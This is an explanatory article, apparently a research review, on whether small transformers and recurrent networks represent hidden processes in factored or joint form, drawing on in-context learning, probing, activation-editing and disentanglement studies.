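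This repair works well when the scenario lasts, because evidence accumulates, the weights usually approach 0 and 1, and the correlation fades. In the noisy data that Shai and colleagues use, however, a new hidden choice at every token determines whether the token reflects all five parts or is random. Knowing that one token was noise doesn't help predict whether the next one will be. A sequence of eight tokens, the length in their main experiments, has 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of genuine and noisy tokens, and the parts are independent only once the pattern is known. Keeping a separate set of beliefs for every pattern would soon take more space than the joint representation.

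### Inferring the scenario from the prompt

A language model often does a task better after a few examples in its prompt, even though its weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning. On the Bayesian account, which goes back to Xie and colleagues (2021), the tasks from the model's training are hypotheses, or scenarios in the terms used here, and the model infers which one applies using the examples in the prompt as evidence.

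Riechers and colleagues argue that we should expect this from any network that predicts well. When the training data come from several sources, the best possible predictions improve as the context reveals the source. They tested the idea on sequences of coin tosses, each produced by one coin from a bag of coins with different biases, and measured the average penalty at each position.

The theory predicts that the expected penalty on a fair coin rises after the first toss and falls later. For example, a bag might hold three coins that land heads with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Before the first toss, the best prediction for heads is 1/2, and the expected penalty on the fair coin is 1 bit. If the first toss is heads, the weights on the three coins become 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, the predicted probability of heads rises to 7/12, and the expected penalty on the fair coin rises to about 1.02 bits.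 If the first toss is tails, the predicted probability of heads falls to 5/12 and the penalty rises by the same amount. The predictor needs more tosses to identify the coin as fair. The penalty for Riechers and colleagues' transformers also rose early and then fell, close to the calculated curve. How well a network predicts one source therefore depends on which other sources were in its training data.

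However, Riechers and colleagues measured only predictions. With coins, the number of heads and tails so far determines the right weights, so a network could predict correctly by counting them, without representing a weight for any coin. In another experiment, they trained networks on data from two artificial texts, one that mentions Mr. Wonka and one that mentions Mr. Dursley, and the networks learned to predict the right name once it had appeared. A transformer and a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and has no attention mechanism, had almost the same penalty at each position. Riechers and colleagues point out that the two must use different mechanisms, so we can't infer a network's mechanism from its penalty.

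Adapting to the prompt also does not always mean choosing from a list of known scenarios. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on between 4 and 2,048 Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends only on the current one and every state is visible. They compared the networks' outputs with those of two main methods. A retrieval method weights each training chain by how well it explains the sequence, then averages the chains' predictions using those weights. An inference method ignores the training chains and uses the sequence itself to estimate how often each state follows each other state.

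The outputs resembled retrieval when there were few chains and inference when there were many. With intermediate numbers, networks moved from retrieval to inference during training and then slowly back. Park and colleagues note that inference can also be Bayesian, but over a continuous range of possible chains. In a preliminary analysis of the networks' internals, they could reconstruct the training chains' transition probabilities from individual neurons in the retrieval phases. This suggests that the networks had stored how each chain behaves, but it doesn't show whether or where they kept each chain's weight.

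Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found a similar split in three other settings: drawing balls from urns, linear regression and classification. They modelled a network's output as a blend of a memorising predictor, which covers only the training tasks, and a generalising predictor, which covers any task of the same kind. With three fitted parameters, the model explained about 97% of the variance in the networks' regression predictions. The blend's proportions depend on the amount of training and the number of tasks, not on the prompt, so they differ from scenario weights, which exist only inside each predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues worked entirely from outputs, so the close fit can't establish that a network computes either predictor internally.

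The same limit applies to *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), where the scenarios were whole families of regression problems. With enough examples, a transformer's error approached that of an ideal predictor that was given the right family. Noisier data made the family harder to identify, so the weight on the wrong families fell more slowly.

### Looking for scenario weights in the activity

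In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) studied transformers that choose between two hypotheses, a case where the likelihood ratio determines the best decision. The transformers approximated the quantity needed for this decision, though possibly on a stretched or compressed scale. The layer at which a linear probe could read the decision varied with the task. The computation looked like a sum of many small contributions when the hypotheses differed in their averages, and like a longer series of steps when they differed in their variances. So transformers may not store a scenario's weight in any single place.

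*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) addresses the possibility that a network is only counting. In a transformer trained on a set of Markov chains, the paper identifies a "task vector", a pattern of activity that carries what the network has inferred about the current chain. This vector could encode the probabilities of the chains or just how often each state follows another. Linear probes recovered the identity of the chain much more clearly than these frequencies, and experiments that replaced the vector indicated that the network's predictions rely on it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a vector that encodes one of these will also contain a good deal of information about the other.

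*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) shows most clearly how a network can represent scenario weights geometrically. Each training task has its own vector, and the network's activity is approximately a weighted average of these vectors. In all three settings tested, the weights in this average closely followed the correct Bayesian weights as the context grew. With three tasks, the activity would move within a triangle that has one task's vector at each corner, much as the belief about a three-state process does. The approximation was worse early in the sequence and better in later layers.

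This is good evidence that small transformers can give scenario weights their own directions. It is weaker evidence about beliefs within a scenario. A coin has no hidden state and the state of a Markov chain is the last token, so the only thing to infer is which coin or chain produced the tokens. A test to decide between the accounts with 21 and 485 numbers would need scenarios that each have several hidden parts.

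The most direct evidence from a full-sized language model comes from an intervention. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B, which has about eight billion adjustable weights, whether it would say various statements. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier answers in the style of a persona, such as a narcissist. The answer that matched the persona was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the rest, so a general tendency to answer "yes" couldn't produce the result.

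Bigelow and colleagues also changed the activity directly. They took the average difference in activity between two contrasting sets of prompts and added a multiple of it, m, while the model was running. If this acts like a change in the persona's initial weight, and the N examples act as evidence, the two effects should add up on the logarithmic scale:

log odds of the persona = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

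Here a, b, γ and α are fitted constants. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the persona more likely than not.

The exponent 1 − α departs from the simple Bayesian rule, under which equally informative examples each add the same amount to the log odds. In Llama, later examples add less. The intervention usually worked in only one or a few layers, failed when m was too large, and had no clear effect in some other models. Within those limits, one direction of activity behaves like the weight of a scenario. But Bigelow and colleagues tested only choices between a persona and its absence, so they don't show how a model arranges many rival personas, or what else it tracks under each one.

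## Do small networks find the parts when the data are made of parts?

When small transformers train on data made of independent parts, they use about as many dimensions as a factored representation needs, and far fewer than a joint one needs. Shai and colleagues showed this for five hidden processes running side by side, and Ehrlich and colleagues found a similar result for processes that respond to one another. The cause is less clear. Some of the pattern could come from how a transformer turns its final activity into predictions, and that part would be weak evidence of how the network tracks the hidden processes.

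### Five processes in one token

At each step, Shai and colleagues' three Mess3 processes each emit one of three symbols, and their two Bloch Walks each emit one of four. Each token stands for one combination of the five symbols, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens, plus a marker for the start of a sequence.

In the numbering that Shai and colleagues describe, token 347 means the symbols 2, 1, 2, 0 and 3, and token 348 means 0, 2, 2, 0 and 3. The input doesn't show that these tokens share their last three symbols. The network starts with an unrelated random vector for each token, so it can learn which tokens are alike only from the statistics of the sequences.

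The main transformer has four layers with three attention heads each, and each training update uses 25,000 sequences of eight tokens. Shai and colleagues trained without weight decay, a common technique that pulls all weights toward zero, so weight decay can't explain a small representation.

The network's residual stream is 120 numbers wide, which is too narrow for the joint belief. That belief has 242 dimensions, and capturing even 95% of its variance takes 135. If the network factors, it may be only because it lacked room for the joint belief. Shai and colleagues therefore also trained transformers with a residual stream of 480 numbers, which has room for all 242 dimensions.

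### About eleven dimensions

Linear probes recovered the beliefs about all five processes from the trained network's activity. A probe can do this with either form of representation, so the main evidence is the number of dimensions the activity occupies.

Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance in the activity. During roughly the first thousand updates, the number fell below 10, then rose slightly and settled at 11. The factored form predicts 10. The wider network and networks trained on sequences of 33 and 101 tokens gave similar results, so a shortage of space can't be the whole explanation.

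A small number of dimensions doesn't guarantee that each part has its own dimensions. Shai and colleagues used what they call a vary-one analysis to find the directions belonging to one process. They held the symbols of the other four processes fixed and varied only that process's symbols. For each fixed setting, they subtracted the average activity to remove the contribution of the four fixed processes, then found the principal components of what remained.

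By the 95% standard, the five processes' dimensions added up to 14, while the five datasets together occupied 12. The two numbers would be equal if no two processes shared a direction, so there was a little sharing. Each Bloch Walk also spread over about four dimensions, although its beliefs vary in only two.

The totals can match even when the subspaces aren't perpendicular, although Shai and colleagues treat a match as a sign that they are. For example, two lines that cross at 45 degrees have one dimension each and together span two. Shai and colleagues also use a measure that does depend on the angles between two subspaces. It averages the squared cosines of those angles, which gives 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular, 1 if one contains the other, and 1/2 for the two lines.

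This overlap dropped markedly during training for all ten pairs of processes, but only for the first two principal components of each. The later components, which carry relatively little variance, still overlapped. The untrained networks' subspaces overlapped substantially, so training produced the separation. Low overlap after training would not show this on its own, because two planes chosen at random in 120 dimensions have an average overlap of only about 0.02.

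Factoring also appears before the network has combined any tokens. After training, the embedding, the table that gives each token its starting vector, had only about 12 directions of appreciable size. Encoding the five symbols separately takes 12 dimensions. A symbol with three possible values needs two dimensions, because the values can sit at the corners of a triangle, and a symbol with four possible values needs three. Three of the symbols have three values and two have four, so the total is 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. Each token's vector was roughly a sum of five smaller vectors, one for each symbol. Tokens 347 and 348, for example, would have three of the five in common.

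### Dependent parts and recurrent networks

Shai and colleagues also tested a chain of dependent processes, for which factoring should still lose nothing. The first Mess3 process runs as before, and the symbol each process emits determines which version of the next process runs at that step. The versions have different transition probabilities, so the network has to update its belief about each later process differently depending on the symbol emitted by the process before it.

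The transformer again had an effective dimension of 10, and probes recovered all five beliefs. The vary-one analysis can't be used on this chain because changing one process's symbols changes the dynamics of the next, so the evidence here is the probe fits and the dimension count.

The results for recurrent networks were less exact. These networks carry a vector of activity, the hidden state, from each token to the next. Shai and colleagues used the five independent processes to train plain recurrent networks and LSTMs, a variant with extra components for keeping information over many steps.

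| Network | Width | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 32 | About 10 dimensions for 95% of the variance |
| Plain recurrent | 64 | About 16 dimensions |
| LSTM | 32 | More than 10, similar to the plain network of width 64 |
| Plain recurrent | 256 | Closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one |

Only the network of width 256 was large enough for the joint form, so it provides the best evidence that recurrent networks also favour factoring. But the increase from 10 to 16 dimensions occurred in networks still far too small for the joint form, so the extra dimensions must contain something other than a complete joint belief. Shai and colleagues leave open whether the difference from transformers comes from an inductive bias or from the course of training.

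### Agents that respond to each other

In Ehrlich and colleagues' experiments, each agent's output determines which version of its own process the other agent runs next. The main pair is a three-state agent based on the Mess3 process and a two-state agent based on the fractal2 process. The network receives both outputs as a single token. The factored form needs five dimensions and the joint form needs 11. Either would fit easily in the transformer's residual stream, which has 120 dimensions.

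By the end of training, linear probes accounted for at least 99.2% of the variance in the correct beliefs about each agent. This is less impressive than it looks, because when Ehrlich and colleagues swapped the agents' roles, probes accounted for at least 83% before any training. Probes can do this well on an untrained network because it has a different random vector for each token and position, from which a probe can compute any function of the latest token and its position. The latest token alone reveals much about the current belief.

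The improvement during training is better evidence. In the swapped version, the unexplained share fell from as much as 17% to 0.2% or less. Probes for the belief two positions earlier did much worse, and probes for beliefs taken from shuffled sequences failed completely. Almost all of the improvement was present after the second of the four layers.

Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether the network's predictions depend on these representations. They fitted a linear map from beliefs to activity and used it to calculate how the activity in one sequence should change if the correct belief about the first agent were replaced with the one from another sequence. They then added that change to the network's activity. This was meant to leave the belief about the second agent the same. Finally, they compared the network's prediction with the one that Bayes' rule gives for the new combination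 of beliefs.

The intervention closed about 98% of the gap between the unedited prediction and the target. When Ehrlich and colleagues moved the belief only part of the way from b to b′, the prediction moved to about the right intermediate point, so the network had not just memorised a set of possible beliefs.

Ehrlich and colleagues report that, for the edits to work, it was crucial to fit a map from beliefs to activity instead of reversing a probe that predicts beliefs from activity. Probes sometimes picked up directions with little variance that tracked the belief but had little effect on the output. A good probe fit therefore doesn't establish that the network uses the direction the probe found.

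The edits were unreliable for one type of agent, which has two states and works like the clicking machines behind the wall. Ehrlich and colleagues paired it with a Mess3 agent in both orders.

| Order of the agents | Belief edited | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3 first | Mess3 | 74% |
| Mess3 first | Clicking agent | 90% |
| Clicking agent first | Clicking agent | 69% |
| Clicking agent first | Mess3 | −41% |

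The negative number means the edit left the prediction further from the target than it was without the edit. In that case, changing the Mess3 belief also disturbed the network's encoding of the other agent. Removing the part of the edit that fell in the other agent's subspace raised the result to 14%, which is still a failure. Every setup without a clicking agent scored at least 96%.

Overlap between the agents' subspaces doesn't explain these failures. It ranged from 0.13 to 0.58 across all the setups, including those where the edits worked well. Ehrlich and colleagues don't have an explanation yet. The overlap also limits the claim about separate directions, because the agents' beliefs can be distinct enough to edit separately without lying in the perpendicular subspaces that the Factored World Hypothesis requires.

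### More agents

The difference between the factored and joint forms should grow quickly with the number of parts. Ehrlich and colleagues tested this with a version of the game of telephone, in which two to five Mess3 agents form a ring and each agent's output becomes the next one's input. Each agent adds eight dimensions to the factored form and multiplies the number of joint combinations by nine.

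| Agents | Factored dimensions in theory | Joint dimensions in theory | Dimensions for 95% of the joint form's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 728 | 19 |
| 4 | 32 | 6,560 | 52 |
| 5 | 40 | 59,048 | 124 |

The values in the last column are much smaller than those in the column before it because most of the joint form's directions hardly vary. With three agents, the value is even smaller than the theoretical size of the factored form, so comparing a network's effective dimension with a theoretical maximum would be misleading. Ehrlich and colleagues instead applied the 95% standard to the factored beliefs too. For three, four and five agents, the network's effective dimension differed from the factored value by at most one. The joint form needed 2.5 times as many dimensions with three agents and 11 times as many with five.

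With three agents, transformers with residual streams of 60, 120 and 240 numbers had nearly the same effective dimension. Each was wide enough to hold the 19 dimensions that contain most of the joint form's variance, but not all 728.

In another experiment, the networks matched the factored form poorly. Ehrlich and colleagues drew five pairs of agents at random, each agent with five states, and trained one network on the full output of each pair. The correct factored beliefs needed eight dimensions to explain 95% of the variance, but the networks used 16 on average, ranging from 10 to 21. For one pair, they also calculated the joint form, which needed 23 dimensions. The network for that pair used 16, about halfway between the factored and joint forms, even though its predictions were nearly as good as possible.

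The extra dimensions may not represent joint beliefs. These networks choose among nine tokens and a start marker, so at most ten directions of activity can directly affect their output. Some of the 16 dimensions must therefore have no direct effect on the prediction, and are perhaps left over from earlier layers. Ehrlich and colleagues describe the effective dimension as a loose upper estimate of the size of the belief representation. But if this estimate can be twice the correct value here, its close agreement in the Mess3 experiments may partly reflect the choice of process.

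### Separate beliefs can share attention heads

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 workshop paper, studies transformers trained on the same kind of factored data and finds that a network that represents five parts in five subspaces need not have a separate circuit to update each one.

An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. It gives each position a weight, with the weights adding up to one, transforms the vector at each position, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the residual stream. The transformation can send information about different parts into different subspaces, and in different amounts.

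Suppose that the belief about one part needs equal contributions from the last two tokens, while the belief about another needs 80% from the latest token and 20% from the one before. One solution is to give each part its own head:

| | Weight on the latest token | Weight on the token before |
|---|---|---|
| Head for the first part | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head for the second part | 0.8 | 0.2 |

But one head could also put all its weight on the latest token and the other all its weight on the token before. Half of the first part's update would then come from each head, while the second part would get 80% of its update from one head and 20% from the other. Both solutions add exactly the same vectors to the residual stream, but in this one each head contributes to both parts.

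The paper finds that correct updates constrain only the total contribution of all the heads, so the heads can divide the work in many ways. A head may specialise in one part, work with others on one part, or contribute to several parts. The division depends on the number of heads, the course of training and the generator's spectrum, which describes how quickly the influence of past states fades. Shai and colleagues' main network had three heads per layer for five processes, so no single layer could give each process its own head.

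The paper also introduces effective subspace attention, a measure that adds up what all the heads contribute to one part's subspace from each earlier position. This sum can closely match the theoretical update even when each head's attention pattern looks meaningless. A researcher who examined the heads one at a time might wrongly conclude that the network had no orderly way of tracking the parts.

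Heads do specialise in some networks. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a transformer that fills in Sudoku grids and identifies heads that each deal with a particular group of rows, columns or boxes. When a digit is already in a column, the head for that column lowers the score for placing it there again. In a language model, by contrast, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the attention weights into simpler components and finds that most of them have nonzero weights in every head of their layer. According to the paper, this is only weak evidence that the computation itself is spread across heads. The dimension counts don't show how either network's circuits are organised, which is a separate question from how it represents the data.

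### What the output layer might explain

The final step of a transformer is a linear layer that gives each token a score. The network then exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum to get probabilities. Apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens, the score of a token is therefore the logarithm of its predicted probability. When the parts are independent, a token's probability is the product of its symbols' probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

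log P(token) = log P₁(z₁) + log P₂(z₂) + log P₃(z₃) + log P₄(z₄) + log P₅(z₅)

Here zₙ is the symbol from process n. All 432 scores depend on only 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 17 logarithms. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the prediction, which removes one dimension for each process and leaves 12. If a network's final activity contained only these logarithms, it would have an effective dimension of at most 12, with a separate contribution from each process. Shai and colleagues measured an effective dimension of 11.

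This is reasoning, not an experimental finding, and it is approximate because the network rescales its activity just before the output layer. But it suggests that a linear output layer may itself favour a factored form. The joint form would be inconvenient for such a layer, since the logarithms of the token probabilities are not weighted sums of the joint belief's entries. This would also help explain why each Bloch Walk took up more than two dimensions, because the log probabilities of four symbols need three dimensions.

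The probe results don't rule this out, because in these data the next-symbol probabilities of each process determine the belief about it. With Shai and colleagues' settings, the probability of any Mess3 symbol always lies between 0.26 and 0.48, and the logarithm is nearly linear over that range. A linear probe for the belief would therefore fit well even if the network stored only the logarithms of these probabilities.

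Where the measurements were made makes the problem worse. Shai and colleagues counted dimensions after the last layer, where a transformer's activity goes only to the output and not to later positions. Its form there needn't match the form in which the network carries information forward. Ehrlich and colleagues made their edits at the same point. Their edits show that the output layer uses largely separate directions for the two agents' beliefs, but they can't show that the network would compute its next belief from the edited one. A better test would be to edit the activity in an earlier layer and then run the network on several more tokens.

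The recurrent networks partly avoid this objection, because they make predictions from their hidden state, which is also their only memory. They too stayed far below the joint prediction, although they matched the factored prediction less closely. The factored embedding provides evidence from the transformer's input, but it concerns the symbols within a single token, not beliefs built up from many tokens.

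Variance is also an imperfect guide to what a network stores. A network could hold the complete joint form but enlarge the ten directions that carry the separate beliefs and keep the other 232 small. If those 232 together held less than 5% of the variance, the count would still be ten, even though later weights could magnify them when needed. Ehrlich and colleagues raise a related concern about superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Counting principal components can't reveal how many features share a direction.

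A more direct test would be to fit a linear probe to the product of the beliefs about two parts, such as the probability that two processes are both in their first state. The joint form contains this probability as a sum of entries, even if its directions are small. A purely factored form doesn't contain it, because no weighted sum of two separate probabilities equals their product in every context.

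Training a network on several parallel copies of the process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit would also help, because the network would have to remember more about each copy than its next-symbol probabilities. If the middle layers kept that extra information in separate subspaces too, the output layer would not be enough to explain the separation.

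## Do networks prefer parts when the data do not divide cleanly?

Transformers trained on data that do not factor cleanly begin with about as few dimensions as a factored representation needs. They add more later if the noise or hidden information that ties the parts together is strong enough. It is still unclear whether they begin this way because they prefer parts or only because they learn strong patterns before weak ones.

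The widest transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on independent parts was wide enough to represent them jointly, but it still represented them separately. It lost no accuracy by doing so, so this shows at most a preference for separate parts when both forms fit the data equally well. Only data whose parts stay correlated can reveal a stronger preference, because fitting such data accurately favors the joint form.

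### Replacing tokens with noise

Shai and colleagues made such data by corrupting the tokens from their five independent processes. Each token had a fixed probability of being replaced by a random one. The replacements are unmarked and don't affect the hidden processes. As in the two-coin example, this makes the observer's beliefs about the parts depend on one another.

They trained networks at noise levels of 0, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. At every level, the activity collapsed to about ten dimensions within hundreds of updates, by the usual 95% standard. After that, the results depended on the noise level.

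| Share of tokens replaced | Later in training |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 5% | The variance stays concentrated almost as in the noise-free network |
| 10% to 50% | The variance gradually spreads over more directions, and more so at higher noise |

Even at 50% noise, the final distribution of variance was much closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one. In their main text, Shai and colleagues describe the activity at 20% noise as settling close to the factored dimensionality, but in their appendix they list 20% among the levels where the network needs more dimensions. These descriptions could both be true if the network added some dimensions but still used far fewer than the joint form needs.

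### What factoring costs in this experiment

We can use the published settings of the processes to calculate how much accuracy is at stake when a sequence begins. Suppose the first token contains the symbol 0 from two of the Mess3 processes. If the token is genuine, each of these processes is now in its first state with probability 0.6. If the token is noise, the observer has learned nothing, and each probability is 1/3. All 432 tokens are equally likely at the start, so the probability that this one is noise equals the noise level. The table gives the probability that both processes are in their first state.

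| Noise level | Correct probability | Product of separate beliefs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3575 | 0.3568 | 0.0007 |
| 5% | 0.3476 | 0.3442 | 0.0034 |
| 20% | 0.3102 | 0.2988 | 0.0114 |
| 50% | 0.2356 | 0.2178 | 0.0178 |

The differences are small, and they matter even less for predicting the next token. An observer could keep separate beliefs about all five processes and treat them as independent. At 20% noise, this would add only about 0.00015 bits to its average penalty on the second token. Using those beliefs instead of giving every token the same probability saves about 0.05 bits, more than 300 times as much. At 1% noise, the added penalty is less than a millionth of a bit.

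These figures are estimates for one position, not measurements, and the extra penalty should rise later in the sequence as the beliefs become more definite. But they are hard to reconcile with Shai and colleagues' statement that the factored form leaves substantial predictive information unused at high noise. At 50% noise, the extra penalty on the second token is still only about 0.00013 bits, because half of the tokens to be predicted are noise.

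### An attractor, or the strongest pattern first?

Shai and colleagues describe the factored form as an attractor that networks find quickly and leave only under sustained pressure from the loss (the average penalty that training lowers). They argue that a network simply finding the lowest-loss solution would not behave this way.

But training lowers the loss step by step from the network's current weights, rather than going straight to the lowest loss. If learning the separate beliefs reduces the loss hundreds of times as much as learning the correlations between them, theories of learning speed predict that a network will learn the separate beliefs first and the correlations much later, even without a preference for parts. A small benefit also produces a weak gradient, so a slow departure from ten dimensions isn't evidence of such a preference. At low noise, the benefit is so small that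 a network might not learn the correlations in any reasonable amount of training.

Both explanations predict what Shai and colleagues saw in the noisy-token data, because the separate beliefs are by far the stronger pattern there. They make different predictions for other data. If factoring is an attractor, a network should favour parts even when the correlations between them are just as useful for prediction. If training depends only on how much each pattern improves prediction, a network should learn the correlations first whenever they are the stronger pattern.

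The early drop also occurs when the data can be factored. The noise-free network's effective dimension fell below ten before settling at 11. Li, Agrawal and colleagues found something similar in two families of language models, OLMo and Pythia, with between 160 million and 12 billion weights. Early in training, the models' representations collapsed. Their dimensionality then expanded substantially, around the time the models' memorisation of short token sequences peaked, and later they became more compressed again.

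The comparison is loose, because Li and colleagues use a different measure of dimension and study natural text, whose parts are unknown. Still, a fall in dimension followed by a rise may be a common feature of next-token training. To tell whether the fall reflects parts, we would need to know what the ten dimensions at the low point represent, which counting them can't show. For the noisy networks, the evidence for an early factored stage is the distribution of variance. Applying the probes and the overlap measure from the noise-free experiment to networks at this stage would give stronger evidence.

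The later rise is also ambiguous. It could mean that the network has begun to store correlations between the parts, but it could also come from the way noise changes the output probabilities. At 20% noise, no token can have a probability much below 0.2/432, however unlikely its symbols are. Because of this floor, the logarithm of a token's probability is no longer a sum of one term for each process, even if the beliefs about the processes are exactly independent. The network may therefore need extra directions in its final activity to represent the floor, and Shai and colleagues usually count dimensions in the final activity.

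A network can store correlations without representing the full joint belief. For two three-state processes, the joint belief has eight dimensions, four for the separate beliefs and four for the correlation between them. Five such processes form ten pairs, so a network could store every pairwise correlation by adding 40 dimensions to the 10 it needs for the separate beliefs. This would capture much of what factoring loses, and the total of 50 dimensions would still be closer to the factored prediction of 10 than to the joint prediction of 242.

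### Two descriptions of the same result

Shai and colleagues have published two versions of their abstract. In the preprint, they write that networks still favour factored representations early in training when the parts are not conditionally independent, "reflecting an inductive bias toward factoring at the cost of fidelity". One page for the paper on the website of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, has the same wording. Another page on the site doesn't mention a bias and instead describes models that "gradually expand their effective dimensionality over training to recover fidelity".

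The two versions emphasise different stages of training, so they don't contradict each other. But the preprint interprets the early stage as a preference, while the other version describes only the later change in the networks. The second description is equally compatible with an attractor and with a network that learns the strongest patterns first.

### Hiding one agent's output

Ehrlich and colleagues also made the parts depend on each other by hiding some of the information that had kept them independent. They used the five random pairs of agents on which networks had matched the factored form poorly. Each agent has five hidden states. The other agent's latest output selects one of three permutations of these states, and the permutation almost determines the agent's next state. The agent then emits one of three symbols, which usually reveals only which group of states the agent has reached.

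An observer who sees both outputs knows which permutation each agent applied, so its beliefs about the two agents stay separate. An observer who sees only one output has to guess some of the permutations. Learning one agent's state would then give a clue to what the other had sent, and so to the other's state. Hiding one output therefore raises the dimension of the correct beliefs from eight to about 22.

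For each pair, Ehrlich and colleagues trained one transformer on both outputs and two more on one output each. All 15 networks came within about 0.006 bits of the lowest possible penalty on their own data. The table shows the effective dimension of each network's final activity.

| Pair of agents | Both outputs visible | Only the first visible | Only the second visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 32 | 24 |
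| 2 | 21 | 42 | 27 |
| 3 | 13 | 27 | 25 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 23 |
| 5 | 20 | 27 | 34 |
| Average | 16 | 28 | 27 |

In all ten comparisons within a pair, the network with one output hidden used more dimensions, by 2 to 21. The output layer can't explain this increase. At most ten directions of the final activity can directly affect the prediction when both outputs are visible, and only four when one is hidden, because the prediction is then one of three symbols or a start marker. If the output layer set the number of dimensions, hiding an output should have reduced it.

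But the increase depends on how much of the variance the dimensions must explain. At 99%, the networks use an average of 45 dimensions with both outputs visible, and 62 and 58 with one hidden. At 80%, the averages are all close to six, and which network uses more varies from pair to pair. For the pair that Ehrlich and colleagues analysed in detail, the correct beliefs need 16 or 17 dimensions at 80% when one output is hidden. Most of the variance in the networks therefore lies in far fewer directions than the theory suggests, and the extra directions carry relatively little of it.

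A higher count also doesn't prove that the extra directions hold the joint belief. A network that receives one output has to infer what the other agent did, and the intermediate results of that inference may also take up directions. A linear probe for joint probabilities would again be a more direct test, if it outperformed one fitted to an untrained network.

Even so, the result counts against a strong and lasting preference for parts. The networks could have used fewer dimensions by treating the agents as independent, but they ended training with more dimensions and near-optimal predictions. Both groups trained small transformers with similar settings, so the data could plausibly explain why their results differ. A hidden output leaves the observer unsure which way an agent's state has moved, and that uncertainty can last, whereas a random token only weakens the evidence at one step. We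 would expect this pattern if networks leave the factored form when it makes their predictions worse by enough. The result doesn't show whether networks prefer parts early in training, because Ehrlich and colleagues compared them at the end.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A direct test would make patterns across parts as useful as patterns within them. For example, a device could toss two coins repeatedly, each at independent random times. Each token would be a noisy reading of the first coin's face, the second coin's face, or whether the two match. A new toss of either coin can change whether they match, so this changes more often than either coin's face does. The device would therefore have to report it more often to make it equally useful.

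The coins are the parts in this design because they are tossed separately. Without the separate tosses, nothing would make the coins more basic than their agreement, because any two of the three facts (how each coin landed and whether they agree) determine the third. A network with a bias toward parts should learn to track the two coins first. If learning speed depends only on the size of the benefit, the network should learn all three facts at about the same speed when they are equally valuable, and agreement first when the experimenter makes it the most valuable. Each fact takes one dimension, so a general tendency toward few dimensions wouldn't favour the coins.

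Another experiment could train a wide transformer on strongly correlated parts until it represents the correlations, then continue training it on independent parts, where the factored and joint forms predict equally well. If the factored form is an attractor, the network should move back toward it, whereas if only the loss matters, its representation should change little. Repeating this from several sets of initial weights, both large and small, would show how much the outcome depends on the starting point.

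The training method also matters. Shai and colleagues used Adam, which divides each weight's updates by the typical size of its recent gradients, partly evening out the difference between strong and weak gradients. If the factored stage lasts because the remaining gradients are weak, it should last longer under plain gradient descent, relative to the time the network needs to learn the parts.

Finally, the experimenter should train the network until its loss stops falling, then compare that loss with two calculated values: the lowest possible loss, and the lowest loss of a predictor that treats its separate beliefs as independent. This comparison needs more precision than Ehrlich and colleagues' estimates of the lowest possible loss, which vary by roughly 0.0014 bits from run to run. That is about ten times the extra loss from factoring that we calculated for the second token at 20% noise.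 Calculating all three losses on the same sequences would remove much of this error.

If a network with enough room for the joint form settled at ten dimensions and the higher of the two calculated losses, that would be good evidence that it favours parts at the expense of accuracy. If it stayed at ten dimensions but had a lower loss than the independent predictor, it would have to be using correlations that the dimension count missed.

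## Where could a bias toward parts come from?

Data alone can't make a network settle on the intended parts. Observations that come from one set of independent parts could equally have come from many others, so a learner that finds the intended set must be biased toward it. That bias could come from how fast networks learn different patterns, a preference for simple functions, the task, pressure to keep activity low, or goals that change during learning.

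### Why the data can't settle the matter

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved this for single observations such as images. In the paper's setting, a generator draws several independent factors, such as an object's size and brightness, and turns them into an observation. The learner sees only the observations.

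Suppose two independent factors follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. If we plot each draw as a point, the points form a round cloud, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates that are also independent and follow the same bell curve. We can then describe the generator as drawing the new coordinates, undoing the rotation, and producing the observation as before. Changing one of the original factors changes both of the new ones, so a representation that separates the factors of one description mixes those of the other. More data wouldn't show which description to use, because both produce the same observations equally often.

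The proof extends this to other distributions by stretching each factor into a bell curve, rotating, and reversing the stretch. For example, suppose two factors are uniform between 0 and 1 and have values 0.9 and 0.5. The matching points on the bell curve are 1.28 and 0. The rotation turns both into 0.91, which corresponds to 0.82 on the original scale. If the first factor drops to 0.5, both new factors also drop to 0.5.

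Locatello and colleagues leave open that the task is possible, because real generators may have structure that a suitable bias can exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) also points out that the theorem doesn't account for such structure. Sequences can supply some of it. For the printer's letters, asking about each machine in turn gives a smaller description than other pairs of questions do, because each machine has its own memory. But this helps only a learner that is already biased toward small descriptions.

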